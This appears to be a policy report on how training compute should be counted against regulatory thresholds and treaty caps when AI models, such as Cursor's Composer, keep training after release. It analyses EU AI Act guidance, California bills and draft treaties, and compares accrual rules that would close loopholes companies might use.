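| Live conversations trained on | The same 5 billion tokens, forward only | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.33 |
| Scoring | A model of Composer's size reads every token once | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.33 |
| Testing | 2,000 attempts at test tasks | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.02 |
| Rejected updates | One update in four fails its tests | 3.2 × 10²⁰ per deployed update | 0.33 |
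| All serving | 500 billion tokens, including the 5 billion above | 3.2 × 10²² | 33 |

The second row counts a forward pass in addition to the one included in the weight change, because the computer runs two. The first generates the answer for the user. The second runs later, on the training computers, and keeps the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes this arrangement for training on simulated sessions before release. One service generates the sessions and records which groups of weights handled each token, and the trainer then repeats the forward pass using the same groups. Live training needs a second pass for the same reason. Counting the first pass too raises the total by a third, to 1.28 × 10²¹ FLOP per cycle.

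Scoring can take almost no compute. For Tab, the software only has to check whether the user accepted the suggestion. Recognising a dissatisfied message is harder and may require a language model. The table assumes a version that uses a lot of compute. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes another form of feedback that takes extra compute. When the model makes a mistake, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point and runs the model again. It then trains the model to behave without the hint more like it does with the hint. The extra pass needs to cover only the faulty step if the computer has kept its results for the earlier text. Cursor used this method in training Composer 2.5 but doesn't say whether the live updates use it.

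There is a good case for counting the compute used for scoring, since the scores determine which way the weights move, but existing practice mostly leaves it out. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff explain that the usual sum covers pre-training and post-training but omits the compute for building and running models that supply rewards. They add that the quality of those rewards directly affects what the trained model can do.

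At this scale, 2,000 test attempts take only 2 per cent as much compute as the weight change. The table allows ten times the 14,286 tokens per task that Composer 2.5 averaged on a recent version of CursorBench, to cover the files and command results the model has to read. Testing compute depends on the number of tests, not the size of the update, so the same tests would add 19 per cent if Cursor trained on only half a billion tokens per cycle.

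Rejected updates are harder to classify. Cursor doesn't report how often a new checkpoint fails its tests. If it throws away a bad checkpoint and restarts from the previous one, none of the rejected training remains in the model users get. Developers don't usually count failed work before release either, and there is a lot of it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most research and development compute spending goes to work other than the final training run.

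But leaving out rejected updates would create an easy way round a cap. A company could train eight updates in every cycle and deploy only the one that tests best. It would spend 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP on weight changes and report 9.6 × 10²⁰. The seven rejected updates would have helped to improve the model, because the company needed them to pick the best one. Counting every update that reaches the testing stage avoids this, and inspectors wouldn't have to decide why the company rejected one.

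All the rows in the table except the last add up to about twice the compute used for the weight change alone, but including the last row would change the result completely. The factor of two matters for a company close to a compute cap, though it is a smaller uncertainty than the number of tokens.

### When serving users also supplies the training data

With 100 tokens served for every token trained on, serving and the weight change together use 3.3 × 10²² FLOP per cycle, about 34 times as much as the weight change alone. Over a year, this adds up to 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one and a half times all the compute used for Composer 2.5 before its release.

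The ratio of a hundred to one is an assumption, as Cursor hasn't published Composer's traffic. It implies 2.4 trillion tokens a day, which is large but possible, since Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 2 trillion a day. The sample disclosure form by Larsen and Dean, in which a company trains on 2 per cent of its serving, would imply a ratio of fifty to one and a total about 18 times the weight change. Token counts can also overstate serving compute, because in a long session the software sends the same files and messages to the model at every step, and the server reuses its earlier results for much of that text. Cursor charges 20 cents per million tokens for reused input and 50 cents for new input.

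Live conversations should arguably be treated as ordinary service because they would have happened anyway. A programmer who asks Composer to fix a bug pays for the answer and gets it whether or not Cursor later trains on the exchange. If all serving counted, two companies could make identical updates to identical models, and the one with more customers would reach the cap first, even though the extra compute did nothing to improve its model. A company's past service would also become training compute whenever the company decided to use old conversations as data.

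One argument for treating live conversations as data generation is that, as Jain explains, each update needs fresh examples from the newest model. Deployment is therefore a step in training as well as a service. Before release, Cursor gets its examples from simulated sessions, in which the model works on practice problems and the company pays for every token. Live conversations partly replace those sessions.

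Other developers also use a lot of compute to generate data. According to Epoch AI, generating text with another model for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent as much compute as pre-training. The EU's AI Act includes generating such data in training compute, while the Biden administration's executive order did not.

Suppose a cap counts the compute used to generate simulated sessions but not live ones. Each simulated token then counts for eight operations per weight, two to generate it and six to train on it, while each live token counts for only the six used in training. A company could reduce its reported compute by a quarter by replacing simulated sessions with the same number of tokens from live customer sessions. That would be an odd incentive, since mistakes in live training reach real users.

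The two arguments mostly concern different tokens. Cursor never trains on 99 per cent of the conversations, and the fact that they would have happened anyway is a strong reason to exclude them. It is a weaker reason to exclude the other 1 per cent, because they replace sessions that Cursor would otherwise have had to generate. Counting only the conversations that enter training adds a third to the compute counted for the weight change, however popular the product is, and removes the incentive to replace generated sessions with customers' conversations. This is an inference from the arithmetic and from Cursor's account of its method. A regulator who cared more about simplicity could reasonably leave out live conversations altogether, which would lower the count by a quarter for every company that trains this way.

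Two cases would still need a rule. The first is conversations that a company collects but doesn't train on. A company might collect and score fifty billion tokens, then train on only the best five billion. Counting all fifty billion would make the cycle's total compute 4.3 times the compute used to change the weights, instead of 1.3 times. The EU's existing rule for synthetic data that a developer generates and discards could serve as a model. The second case is an answer generated only for training, such as a second reply that the company shows to find out which one the user prefers. The user needed only one reply, so the compute for the second is data generation even though it appeared in a live conversation.

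### Weights that vanish after a request

Fast weights change during the conversation. Suppose Composer had a Titans-style memory with 300 million weights. At six operations per weight, updating them would take 1.8 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, about 3 per cent of what the main model uses for the same token. Over a request of 100,000 tokens, the updates would take 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The software would then reset the memory.

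If training means any change to weights, these adjustments count as training. They use 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP over the 500 billion tokens served in a five-hour cycle, nearly as much as the update that changes Composer for all its users, and 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP over a year. A company could therefore double its apparent training compute by adding such a memory to its product, even though every request would still start from the same weights.

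Unlike the central updates, this training does not accumulate from one request to the next. It therefore makes sense to count the compute for updating fast weights as serving, as long as the software resets them after each request. The exemption would need a time or token limit, because an agent that works for months on one continuous task may never reach the end of its "request".

If the memory is saved between conversations, the compute used to adjust it adds up, but slowly. For a user who sent a million tokens a day, it would total 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP after a year, less than a thousandth of the compute used for one central update. The total becomes significant only if a regulator adds up the compute for a great many users' memories.

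### Writing to external memory

Storing a note requires no training. Suppose the model ends a 10,000-token conversation by writing a 200-token summary for future use. Generating the summary takes 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP for the weights if the server still has its cached results from the conversation, and 6.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP if another process has to reread the conversation. Saving the text takes almost no computation. Reading the note takes another 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP in each later conversation that includes it.

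If the process that uses more computation ran after ten million conversations a day, it would use 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than a day of updates in the illustration. A company could use more computation on memory than on retraining, and might improve its product more by doing so. That is a reason to monitor memory systems, but a poor reason to count them under a training cap, because the computation is the same as in any other reply. It would also be hard to write a rule that covered this computation but excluded a user who asks a chatbot to summarise a meeting and saves the result.

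Composer already does something similar within a single task. When the work outgrows the amount of text it can take in, it writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. In reinforcement learning, Cursor applies the reward for the finished task to the summaries as well, so Composer learns to write ones that keep the important details. Teaching the model to write good summaries changes its weights and is part of training. Writing one for a customer is serving, unless the company later trains on it. In that case, the compute that produced the summary has the same reason to be counted as the compute behind any other live conversation.

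## What do laws and treaty drafts say about updates after release?

The most detailed official rules for counting training compute apply to a threshold for extra duties rather than a cap on compute. The European Union's AI Act sets that threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, so companies need to know what to include in their totals. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and several paragraphs are directly relevant to models that keep training after release.

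The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on its own reading, and it has been able to fine companies since 2 August 2026. It may amend or withdraw the guidelines as the technology changes. In May 2026, the only version on its website was still the original from 18 July 2025.

### One model, however many versions

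The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run starts, including after release, as part of one lifecycle. The coding assistant's 1,750 new checkpoints a year therefore all count as one model. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers compress models, merge their weights and train one on another's outputs, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date throughout the lifecycle. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also assess that risk continuously, but it can save the most thorough checks for regular intervals and key decisions, so it doesn't have to repeat the full assessment every five hours.

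A provider can't restart the count by renaming an updated model. If it merges several models or starts training from existing weights, the new model's total must include the compute that produced those weights. For example, Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 from Kimi K2, so K2.5's total includes the compute used to train K2 on 15 trillion tokens.

Providers should estimate the total before pre-training begins. If the estimate is below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, they should still monitor their actual and expected compute throughout the model's lifecycle. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that they will cross it. The coding assistant crosses it after 69 days, but the company knows its update schedule on the day of release, so the two weeks arguably start then or earlier. Providers report their totals to two significant figures, and the company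 would need 83 updates, or about 17 days, to raise the second figure by one.

A model crosses the threshold only once, so later updates don't trigger the same duties again. If Cursor's published shares refer to FLOP, Composer 2.5 was far above 10²⁵ before its first live update. However, a provider above the threshold may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, which a long series of updates could eventually cause.

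### Does the count stop at deployment?

Recital 111 of the Act seems to contradict the Commission. (A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law's provisions but is not binding.) It describes cumulative training compute as including compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. On a narrow reading, the count stops at release, and the coding assistant's total stays at 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP however much it is trained afterwards.

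This reading has some support. Recital 112 assumes that providers can tell before training ends whether they will reach the threshold, because they allocate compute in advance. That is true of a planned training run but not of an open-ended series of updates. The European Commission's guidelines also quote the words "prior to deployment" without explaining why those words don't limit the count.

However, the broader reading, which also counts compute used after release, is stronger. Article 51(2), which is binding, refers to the cumulative compute used for a model's training and sets no end date. The recital lists only what that total "includes", so other compute may count too. After quoting the recital, the Commission tells providers to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute" to the model's capabilities, particularly compute that directly contributes to changing its weights.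 Its instruction to monitor compute throughout the lifecycle would also make little sense if compute used after release didn't count.

The two texts are consistent if "prior to deployment" means before the deployment of each version, since Cursor trains each new checkpoint before deploying it. But this fits poorly with the Commission's view that all the checkpoints are one model, which users first received long ago. It also wouldn't work for fast weights, which change while the model is in service. The Court of Justice could still choose the narrow reading, but until it rules, a provider that stops counting at release takes a legal risk.

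California's legislators avoided the problem in SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the total includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. That covers Cursor's kind of update, though a developer might argue that an update one eight-thousandth the size of the original training isn't "material".

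### Which parts of an update count?

The European Commission lists which kinds of computation providers should include and which they may leave out. The table applies that list to the Composer update cycle, using the earlier illustrative figure of five billion training tokens per cycle.

| Part of the cycle | FLOP | Counts towards 10²⁵? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | Yes | It directly contributes to changing the weights |
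| Live answers used for training | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | Probably | Generating private synthetic data counts |
| Scoring by another model | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | Unclear | Training a reward model is exempt, but the exemption doesn't mention running one |
| Testing | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | No | Purely diagnostic work is exempt |
| Rejected updates | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | Unclear | Discarded data counts, but some failed experiments don't |
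| All other serving | 3.2 × 10²² | No | It contributes nothing to the model's training |

Live answers are the hardest to classify. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. Cursor's live answers are also private text generated by a model, so the wording seems to cover them. But Cursor generates them to serve customers, and the recital refers to activities intended to improve the model.

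If live answers count as synthetic data, the rule on discarded samples could also require counting the compute for every conversation that Cursor collects and scores but leaves out of training. If Cursor collected ten times as many tokens as it trained on, as in the earlier example, including the discarded conversations would more than triple the count. The guidelines give no example involving live customers.

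It is also unclear whether compute used to train rejected updates should count. The Commission exempts compute that improves a model only through lessons that people learn, such as exploratory research or failed experiments in generating data. A single update that fails its tests and is discarded is like a failed experiment. Training eight updates and deploying the best one is more like generating 100 samples to find ten, so all eight should probably count.

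The Commission's main rule also covers changes that the standard formula misses, such as the weight edits in Fan and colleagues' experiment. But read literally, it also includes fast weights that the software resets after every request, because the guidelines don't exempt temporary changes. On that reading, a provider using the Titans-style memory imagined earlier would have to add 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year to its count.

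Providers may use any method of estimation if they judge the result accurate to within 30 per cent. For the coding assistant, that margin is 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in either direction, the same amount of compute as 500 days of updates. The margin is meant for uncertainty, and providers must document their assumptions, so a company may not use it to leave out updates it knows about. Under a cap, though, a company could exceed the limit by a quarter and still have reported its compute correctly.

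### When another company does the updating

Different rules apply when a company modifies someone else's model. The European Commission considers that company a provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission treats a modification as significant if it takes more than a third as much compute as training the original model did. The threshold is relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model.

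A company that passes this test takes on a provider's duties. For an ordinary model, the company's documentation needs to cover only the modification. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified version does too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet the additional duties for such models.

Cursor easily passes the one-third threshold, since its own figures imply that it used more than five times as much compute on Composer 2.5 as Moonshot used for the Kimi model. A company that only retrains Kimi K2.5 on its users' responses is a harder case. One update of 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP is about one six-thousandth of the model's estimated pre-training compute. The company would pass the threshold after about 14 months if its updates are added together, but never if each update counts as a separate modification.

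The Commission's guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular, and don't specify whether to add several together. But the Commission set the threshold at a third because it expects that much training to change a model significantly, and 2,000 small updates can change a model as much as one large one. Its definition of training compute also refers to a total. Adding up one company's updates therefore fits the purpose of the rule better, although a company could reasonably argue that the guidelines don't require it.

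The rule is less clear when different companies make the modifications. If two companies in turn each add 30 per cent of the original compute, the final model has had 60 per cent more training, but neither company has passed the one-third threshold. The same problem arises if a company treats its latest version as the "original model" each time. Each update is then compared with a larger total, so a series of small updates never reaches the threshold.

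If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model. With the lower figure, the updates in the example would pass the limit in about a week if their compute is added together. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes one third as a high threshold that most fine-tuning won't reach. That is probably true of occasional fine-tuning, but not necessarily of a company that retrains its model several times a day.

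It can also be unclear who made an update. With fine-tuning services, a customer may choose the training data while the original provider runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. The answer matters because a provider must count all the compute it uses for later training, whereas another company can use almost a third of the original compute without becoming a provider.

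### A cap on each training run

Among the proposals for caps, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the most detailed definitions. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters through gradient-based or other methods of search or learning. That includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whether or not the model is already in use. It probably also includes the gradient-free edits that Fan and colleagues' model made to itself. The draft bans all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Developers must report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

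Post-training here means any run after a model's pre-training and any training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that they wrote the 10²³ limit with existing models in mind. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Governments couldn't stop people from using those models, but they could prevent large modifications. Under the treaty, Cursor could keep serving Composer 2.5, but no single run of further training could exceed 10²³ FLOP.

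However, the operative wording isn't restricted to old models, and MIRI's *Summary*, a later and shorter account of the draft, doesn't restrict the post-training limit to them either. Under this wording, the limit would affect new models too. Suppose a developer pre-trained a new model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and then used a fifth as much for reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. The reinforcement learning would use 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the post-training limit even though the pre-training was legal.

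The larger gap is for small updates, because the draft's limits apply to each run and Scher and colleagues include no rule for adding successive runs together. In the illustration, a Composer update uses less than a tenth of the compute at which a run must be reported. Cursor could make updates for a full year, totaling more than 10²⁴ FLOP, without reporting any of them. If the whole series counted as one run, it would reach the reporting level in about two days and the post-training limit in 22 days.

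Scher and colleagues may have meant to limit the total, since their commentary describes the thresholds as applying to the "total operations used to train an AI". Their draft also restricts research into training methods designed specifically to evade the compute limits, which might apply to a developer that split one planned run into small pieces. But Cursor's updates are short because its method needs fresh data after every change to the weights. The draft forbids companies to break up chip clusters to avoid monitoring, but it has no similar ban on breaking up training runs. A company in Cursor's position would therefore have the better argument on the draft's wording, though perhaps not on its purpose.

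Treating all the updates as one run would create a different problem. The developer has to hand over all its training code and data before starting a run above 10²² FLOP. A company that trains its model on user data can't do this for a year of updates, because most of the data doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could approve each batch separately, but that comes close to treating each batch as a separate run again.

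The treaty's technical body could close the gap without reopening negotiations. It can propose new definitions and limits, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Its director can also change a FLOP limit immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk. But a lower limit alone wouldn't help much, because developers could make their updates even smaller.

### A cap on the system

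The policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil have drafted a treaty that applies the cap to the AI system instead of the training run. Governments would ban the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and regulate those above 10²¹ FLOP. If updates count, a system that started just below the cap and crossed it after release would become illegal to run or keep, even if its training had been split into smaller runs.

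But the treaty doesn't specify whether updates count. It bases the limit on the compute required to "develop" a system, but doesn't define development or training. If development ends at release, later updates don't count toward the limit. But the treaty's definition of compute covers the resources used to train, validate, deploy and run AI models. If all of these counted, serving the coding assistant alone would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in five days. Miotti and Wasil probably didn't intend either result. One of their examples of an emergency response is stopping a training run just before or after it crosses the limit, which suggests that they were thinking of ordinary training before release.

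The three texts also define the unit of compute differently. The European Commission counts every operation equally, however many bits the computer uses for each number. Scher and colleagues convert operations to their 16-bit equivalent if that gives a higher total, while Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. A regulator therefore couldn't directly compare a company's total under one text with the limit in another.

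Existing models would face different rules under the two treaties. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under their draft, people could continue to use it and modify it within limits. Miotti and Wasil's draft has no exemption for existing systems, so anyone who kept a copy of DeepSeek-V3 would be in breach as soon as the ban applied, even if they never updated it.

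## When should an update count against the cap?

To close the gaps in these drafts, governments would need an accrual rule, which specifies when an update's compute counts and toward which total. The European Commission already counts training over a model's whole life toward its threshold, and Scher and colleagues set a separate limit for post-training. At least three other rules are possible. The formulas, the worked case and the comparison of the five rules are this report's own analysis, though several published arguments are relevant to them.

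### Five rules and one model

Call the compute of the base model *B*, the compute of all updates in the first *t* years after release *U*(*t*), and the cap *C*. Under every rule the base model has to stay within the cap, so *B* ≤ *C*. The rules differ in how they treat the updates:

- If the count stops at release, updates never count.
- Under a lifetime total, *B* + *U*(*t*) ≤ *C*.
- Under a rolling window of *w* years, *U*(*t*) − *U*(*t* − *w*) ≤ *C*. An update drops out of the count once it is older than *w*.
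- Under a separate allowance, *U*(*t*) ≤ *aB*, where *a* is a fixed share, such as 10 per cent.
- Under a fresh count, the company declares a new version at time *s* and starts again from zero, so *U*(*t*) − *U*(*s*) ≤ *C*. Only the first version's count includes *B*.

Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP, the base model took 9 × 10²⁴ to train, and updates add 1.7 × 10²⁴ a year, the earlier estimate for Composer at one update every five hours. The window is twelve months, and the company declares a new version every six months.

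| Rule | Limit on the count | Count after one year | When the company reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count stops at release | 10²⁵ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | Never |
| Lifetime total | 10²⁵ | 1.07 × 10²⁵ | After 7.1 months |
| Twelve-month window | 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Never |
| 10% allowance | 9 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | After 6.4 months |
| Fresh count per version | 10²⁵ | 8.5 × 10²³ | Never |

The lifetime total leaves room for 10²⁴ FLOP of updates, and the allowance permits slightly less. The two amounts are close only because this base model is near the cap. A base model of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be updated for almost three years under the lifetime total, but only three and a half months under the allowance.

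Under the other three rules, the company could keep updating its model indefinitely and still comply. After five years, the model's total training compute would be 1.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 75 per cent more than the cap.

A stricter rolling window always includes the base model, so that *B* + *U*(*t*) − *U*(*t* − *w*) ≤ *C*. With a twelve-month window, the company would reach the cap after 7.1 months, as it does under the lifetime total. But it could then continue at a slower pace of 10²⁴ FLOP a year, because old updates would keep dropping out of the count. With a six-month window, the count would never rise above 9.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the company wouldn't have to slow down.

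### Releasing early and training afterwards

A count that stops at release is the simplest to administer, because the total is final before customers start using the model. Heim and Koessler also give a scientific reason for leaving out later training, which is that scaling laws describe pre-training and there is no comparable evidence for a combined total. But they cite estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They meant the count only as a first filter, which can miss some of that improvement without much harm if other checks follow.

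Under a cap, the rule would be easy to avoid. A company that wanted to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could pause at 5 × 10²⁴, sell the unfinished model to a few customers, and then resume training. The official count would stay at half the cap while the actual total rose to three times the cap.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes the same way around a reporting threshold. A developer takes a model below the threshold and fine-tunes it heavily on general-purpose data, instead of training a larger one from scratch. Inspectors can't rule this out by looking at the type of computation, because pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations.

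SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a gap of this kind. It covered expensive models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and models made by fine-tuning one of those with at least 3 × 10²⁵ more. As Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill, fine-tuning apparently didn't count if the starting model was below 10²⁶. On that reading, a developer could have started with a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10²⁵, and stayed outside the bill.

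The release date is also partly the company's choice, especially if its own staff use the model first. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market when the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or when it affects people's rights in the EU. This probably includes a model that decides which customer accounts to close, but probably not one that only runs research experiments. A coding model that employees use to build the company's product is a borderline case.

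This broad definition of release makes sense when release triggers duties, because the duties then start earlier. But if release ended the count, a company could put a half-trained model to work in its own customer service department, and any later training would not count against the cap. If a government did stop counting at release, it would be safer to define release as general sale for that purpose and keep the broad definition for everything else.

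Some models may never go on sale. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) discusses the possibility that laboratories will use much of their serving compute internally to generate training material for the next model. If a model is used only in this way, its count should stay open as long as anyone trains it. A lifetime total avoids the question of when to close the count, because compute counts equally before and after release.

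### Spreading training over several windows

Rolling windows suit activities whose effects fade, such as a lorry driver's hours at the wheel. Most of what a model learns doesn't fade on a schedule, so a rolling window would drop old updates from the count while their effects remain in the weights.

A company could exploit this by training slowly. If it spent 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year on updates, it would stay under a twelve-month limit of 10²⁵. After three years, the model's total training compute would be 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including the original training. Fixed calendar years would be worse than a rolling window, because the company could use one year's limit in December and the next year's in January, adding 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two months.

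A window with a much lower limit would still be useful for slowing the growth of total compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP a year, for example, the model in the worked case would need nine years to double its total, which would give evaluators time to notice changes. But the window wouldn't cap the total, which could keep growing indefinitely.

### Renaming versions

A rule that restarts the count with each version is even easier to avoid. If the company declared every five-hour update a new version, no version after the first would count for more than 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

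*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that continual learning leaves no natural point at which a model becomes a new version. A regulator could set the threshold at a million interactions with users, or at ten million, but either number would be arbitrary.

Repeated small updates can also add up to a large improvement in a model. Ord describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. Two copies of a model played 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, the software ran the model thousands of times to search through possible continuations, which found better moves than the model would choose by itself. DeepMind then trained the model to predict those better moves directly, and repeated the process with the improved model. Each new model was the previous one with an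 extra stage of training. A fresh count would start every stage at zero, even though the final model's skill came from the whole series.

A rule that restarts the count only when a company trains a new model from random weights would still allow distillation, in which a new model learns from an older model's outputs. The European Commission doesn't require providers to count the compute that trained the older model, although they must count the compute they use to generate private training data from it. In data that Pistillo and Villalobos present, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less training compute.

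A company whose model had reached 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore train an equally good replacement with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would leave room for another three and a half years of updates, ignoring the compute used to generate the data. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for the possibility that reusing models reduces the compute developers need by up to about tenfold. That could be a useful precaution under a threshold, but it would be too crude under a cap, because the replacement could be counted as 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and banned despite being no more capable than the old model.

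A company sometimes benefits from releasing an updated model under its old name. Under the AI Act, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this extra time to the model's entire lifecycle, so a company can keep retraining an old model and get time that it wouldn't get for a new one. Any transition period for a compute cap should therefore specify how much further training an old model may have before it loses its special treatment.

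### Maintaining a model under a lifetime total

Counting all the compute used over a model's lifetime prevents developers from avoiding the cap by releasing the model early, spreading compute across many updates, or renaming the model, as long as the total is tied to the weights and not the name. However, any model that its developer keeps updating will eventually exceed the cap.

*Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) shows why even a narrow model may need regular training. Its language model turns an operator's written request into settings for managing computing resources. New kinds of request appear while the old ones stay in use. Prices, capacities and workloads also change, so the best settings for the same request can change over time.

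Maintenance may also take more compute as a model gets older. In the same paper, an update can replay saved examples from every earlier stage. If each stage added 1,000 new examples and the developer kept 100 from each earlier stage, the first update would use 1,000 examples and the twenty-first would use 3,000. A forecast that assumed constant yearly compute would then give too late a date for reaching the limit.

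To leave room for five years of updates at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year, the company in the worked case would have to release a base model trained with only 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the compute it had planned. Alternatively, it could release the larger model and train a replacement from scratch every seven months. Each replacement would use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to make room for another 10²⁴ of updates, so a rule meant to limit training compute would greatly increase it.

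Governments could reduce this problem by setting a lower limit for base models that developers intend to update. With a limit of 5 × 10²⁴, the company would have almost three years of updates before it reached the overall cap. Ord considers a similar two-level threshold, with the lower level for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of serving compute. He warns that such a scheme is more complex and has fewer clear boundaries. A lower limit for models that will be updated would also rely on developers' stated intentions, so governments would have to ban updates to any model released under the higher limit.

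### A separate allowance

An allowance permits some maintenance even when the base model is at the cap. In the closest published proposal, Pistillo and Villalobos would ignore fine-tuning until it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate", and count it towards the threshold after that. Their proposal therefore adds successive updates together, while the Commission's one-third rule is unclear on this point.

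Like Heim and Koessler, they think most fine-tuning is too small and too common to be worth counting. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They derive the figure of 15 per cent from a scaling law. Measurements of a model's prediction error vary by about 1 per cent, so they look for the smallest increase in compute that lowers the error by 2 per cent:

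0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15.

The calculation shows when additional ordinary training makes a detectable difference, but it doesn't rule out harm from smaller amounts of other kinds of training. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. Reinforcement learning on user feedback might also have larger or smaller effects than the formula suggests, so the 15 per cent figure is at best a starting point for such updates.

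Their proposal would also need changing to work under a cap. In the worked case, updates pass 15 per cent of the original training compute after nine and a half months. No updates count until then, when they all count at once, and the official total jumps from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.035 × 10²⁵. A company subject to a reporting threshold would then have to file a report, but one subject to a cap would be in breach with no earlier sign in its official total that it was getting close.

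A fixed allowance is also unfair to developers of smaller models, as the example with a base model of 5 × 10²⁴ showed. A better version would let each developer use either the allowance or the remaining room under the cap, whichever is larger:

*U*(*t*) ≤ max(*aB*, *C* − *B*)

With a 10 per cent allowance, this gives the company in the worked case the full 10²⁴ FLOP. The allowance matters only for base models above about 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and no model could exceed 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

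A one-time allowance eventually runs out, and maintenance then has to stop. Renewing the allowance every year would solve that, but the total would again grow without limit. If the allowance were 10 per cent of the base model's compute a year, the company could continue maintenance at about half its present pace, and the model's total would double to 1.8 × 10²⁵ in ten years. No formula can provide both a firm cap and unlimited maintenance, so a government has to choose between them. Of the five rules, only the lifetime total keeps the original cap firm. The modified allowance lets the total exceed that cap by a known amount.

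### When to record the compute

The accrual rule also has to specify when an update's compute counts against the cap. It could count when the chips perform the operations, when the company saves the new weights, or when it deploys them to users.

Recording compute at deployment ties the count to what users get and produces one clear entry for each new version. But it allows a company to train well past the cap internally and report nothing until it deploys the result, which would defeat the purpose of treaties that aim to stop people from creating dangerous models at all. It would also leave out rejected updates, so a company could train eight updates, deploy the best, and count only that one.

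Recording compute when the company saves the weights covers models that stay inside the company, but it makes the count depend on when the company chooses to save. Developers also save weights during a run so they can recover from a crash. The company could delay the count by postponing the final save if only that one counted. If every save counts, the company needs to report how much compute it has added since the previous save, or the same work will be counted twice.

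Recording compute as the chips use it avoids these problems and also counts rejected updates. Suppose the 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year covers only updates that reach users, and the company rejects one update for every three it deploys. It then actually uses 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year. Under a lifetime total, it would reach the cap after 5.3 months instead of 7.1.

It is also the only one of the three that would work for every kind of learning after release. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual. It contrasts this with the usual approach, in which people retrain a system periodically, so each update has a beginning and an end. A continual system never stops learning and decides by itself when and how to change. Saving and deploying might then not be separate events, because the weights change in the copy already serving users.

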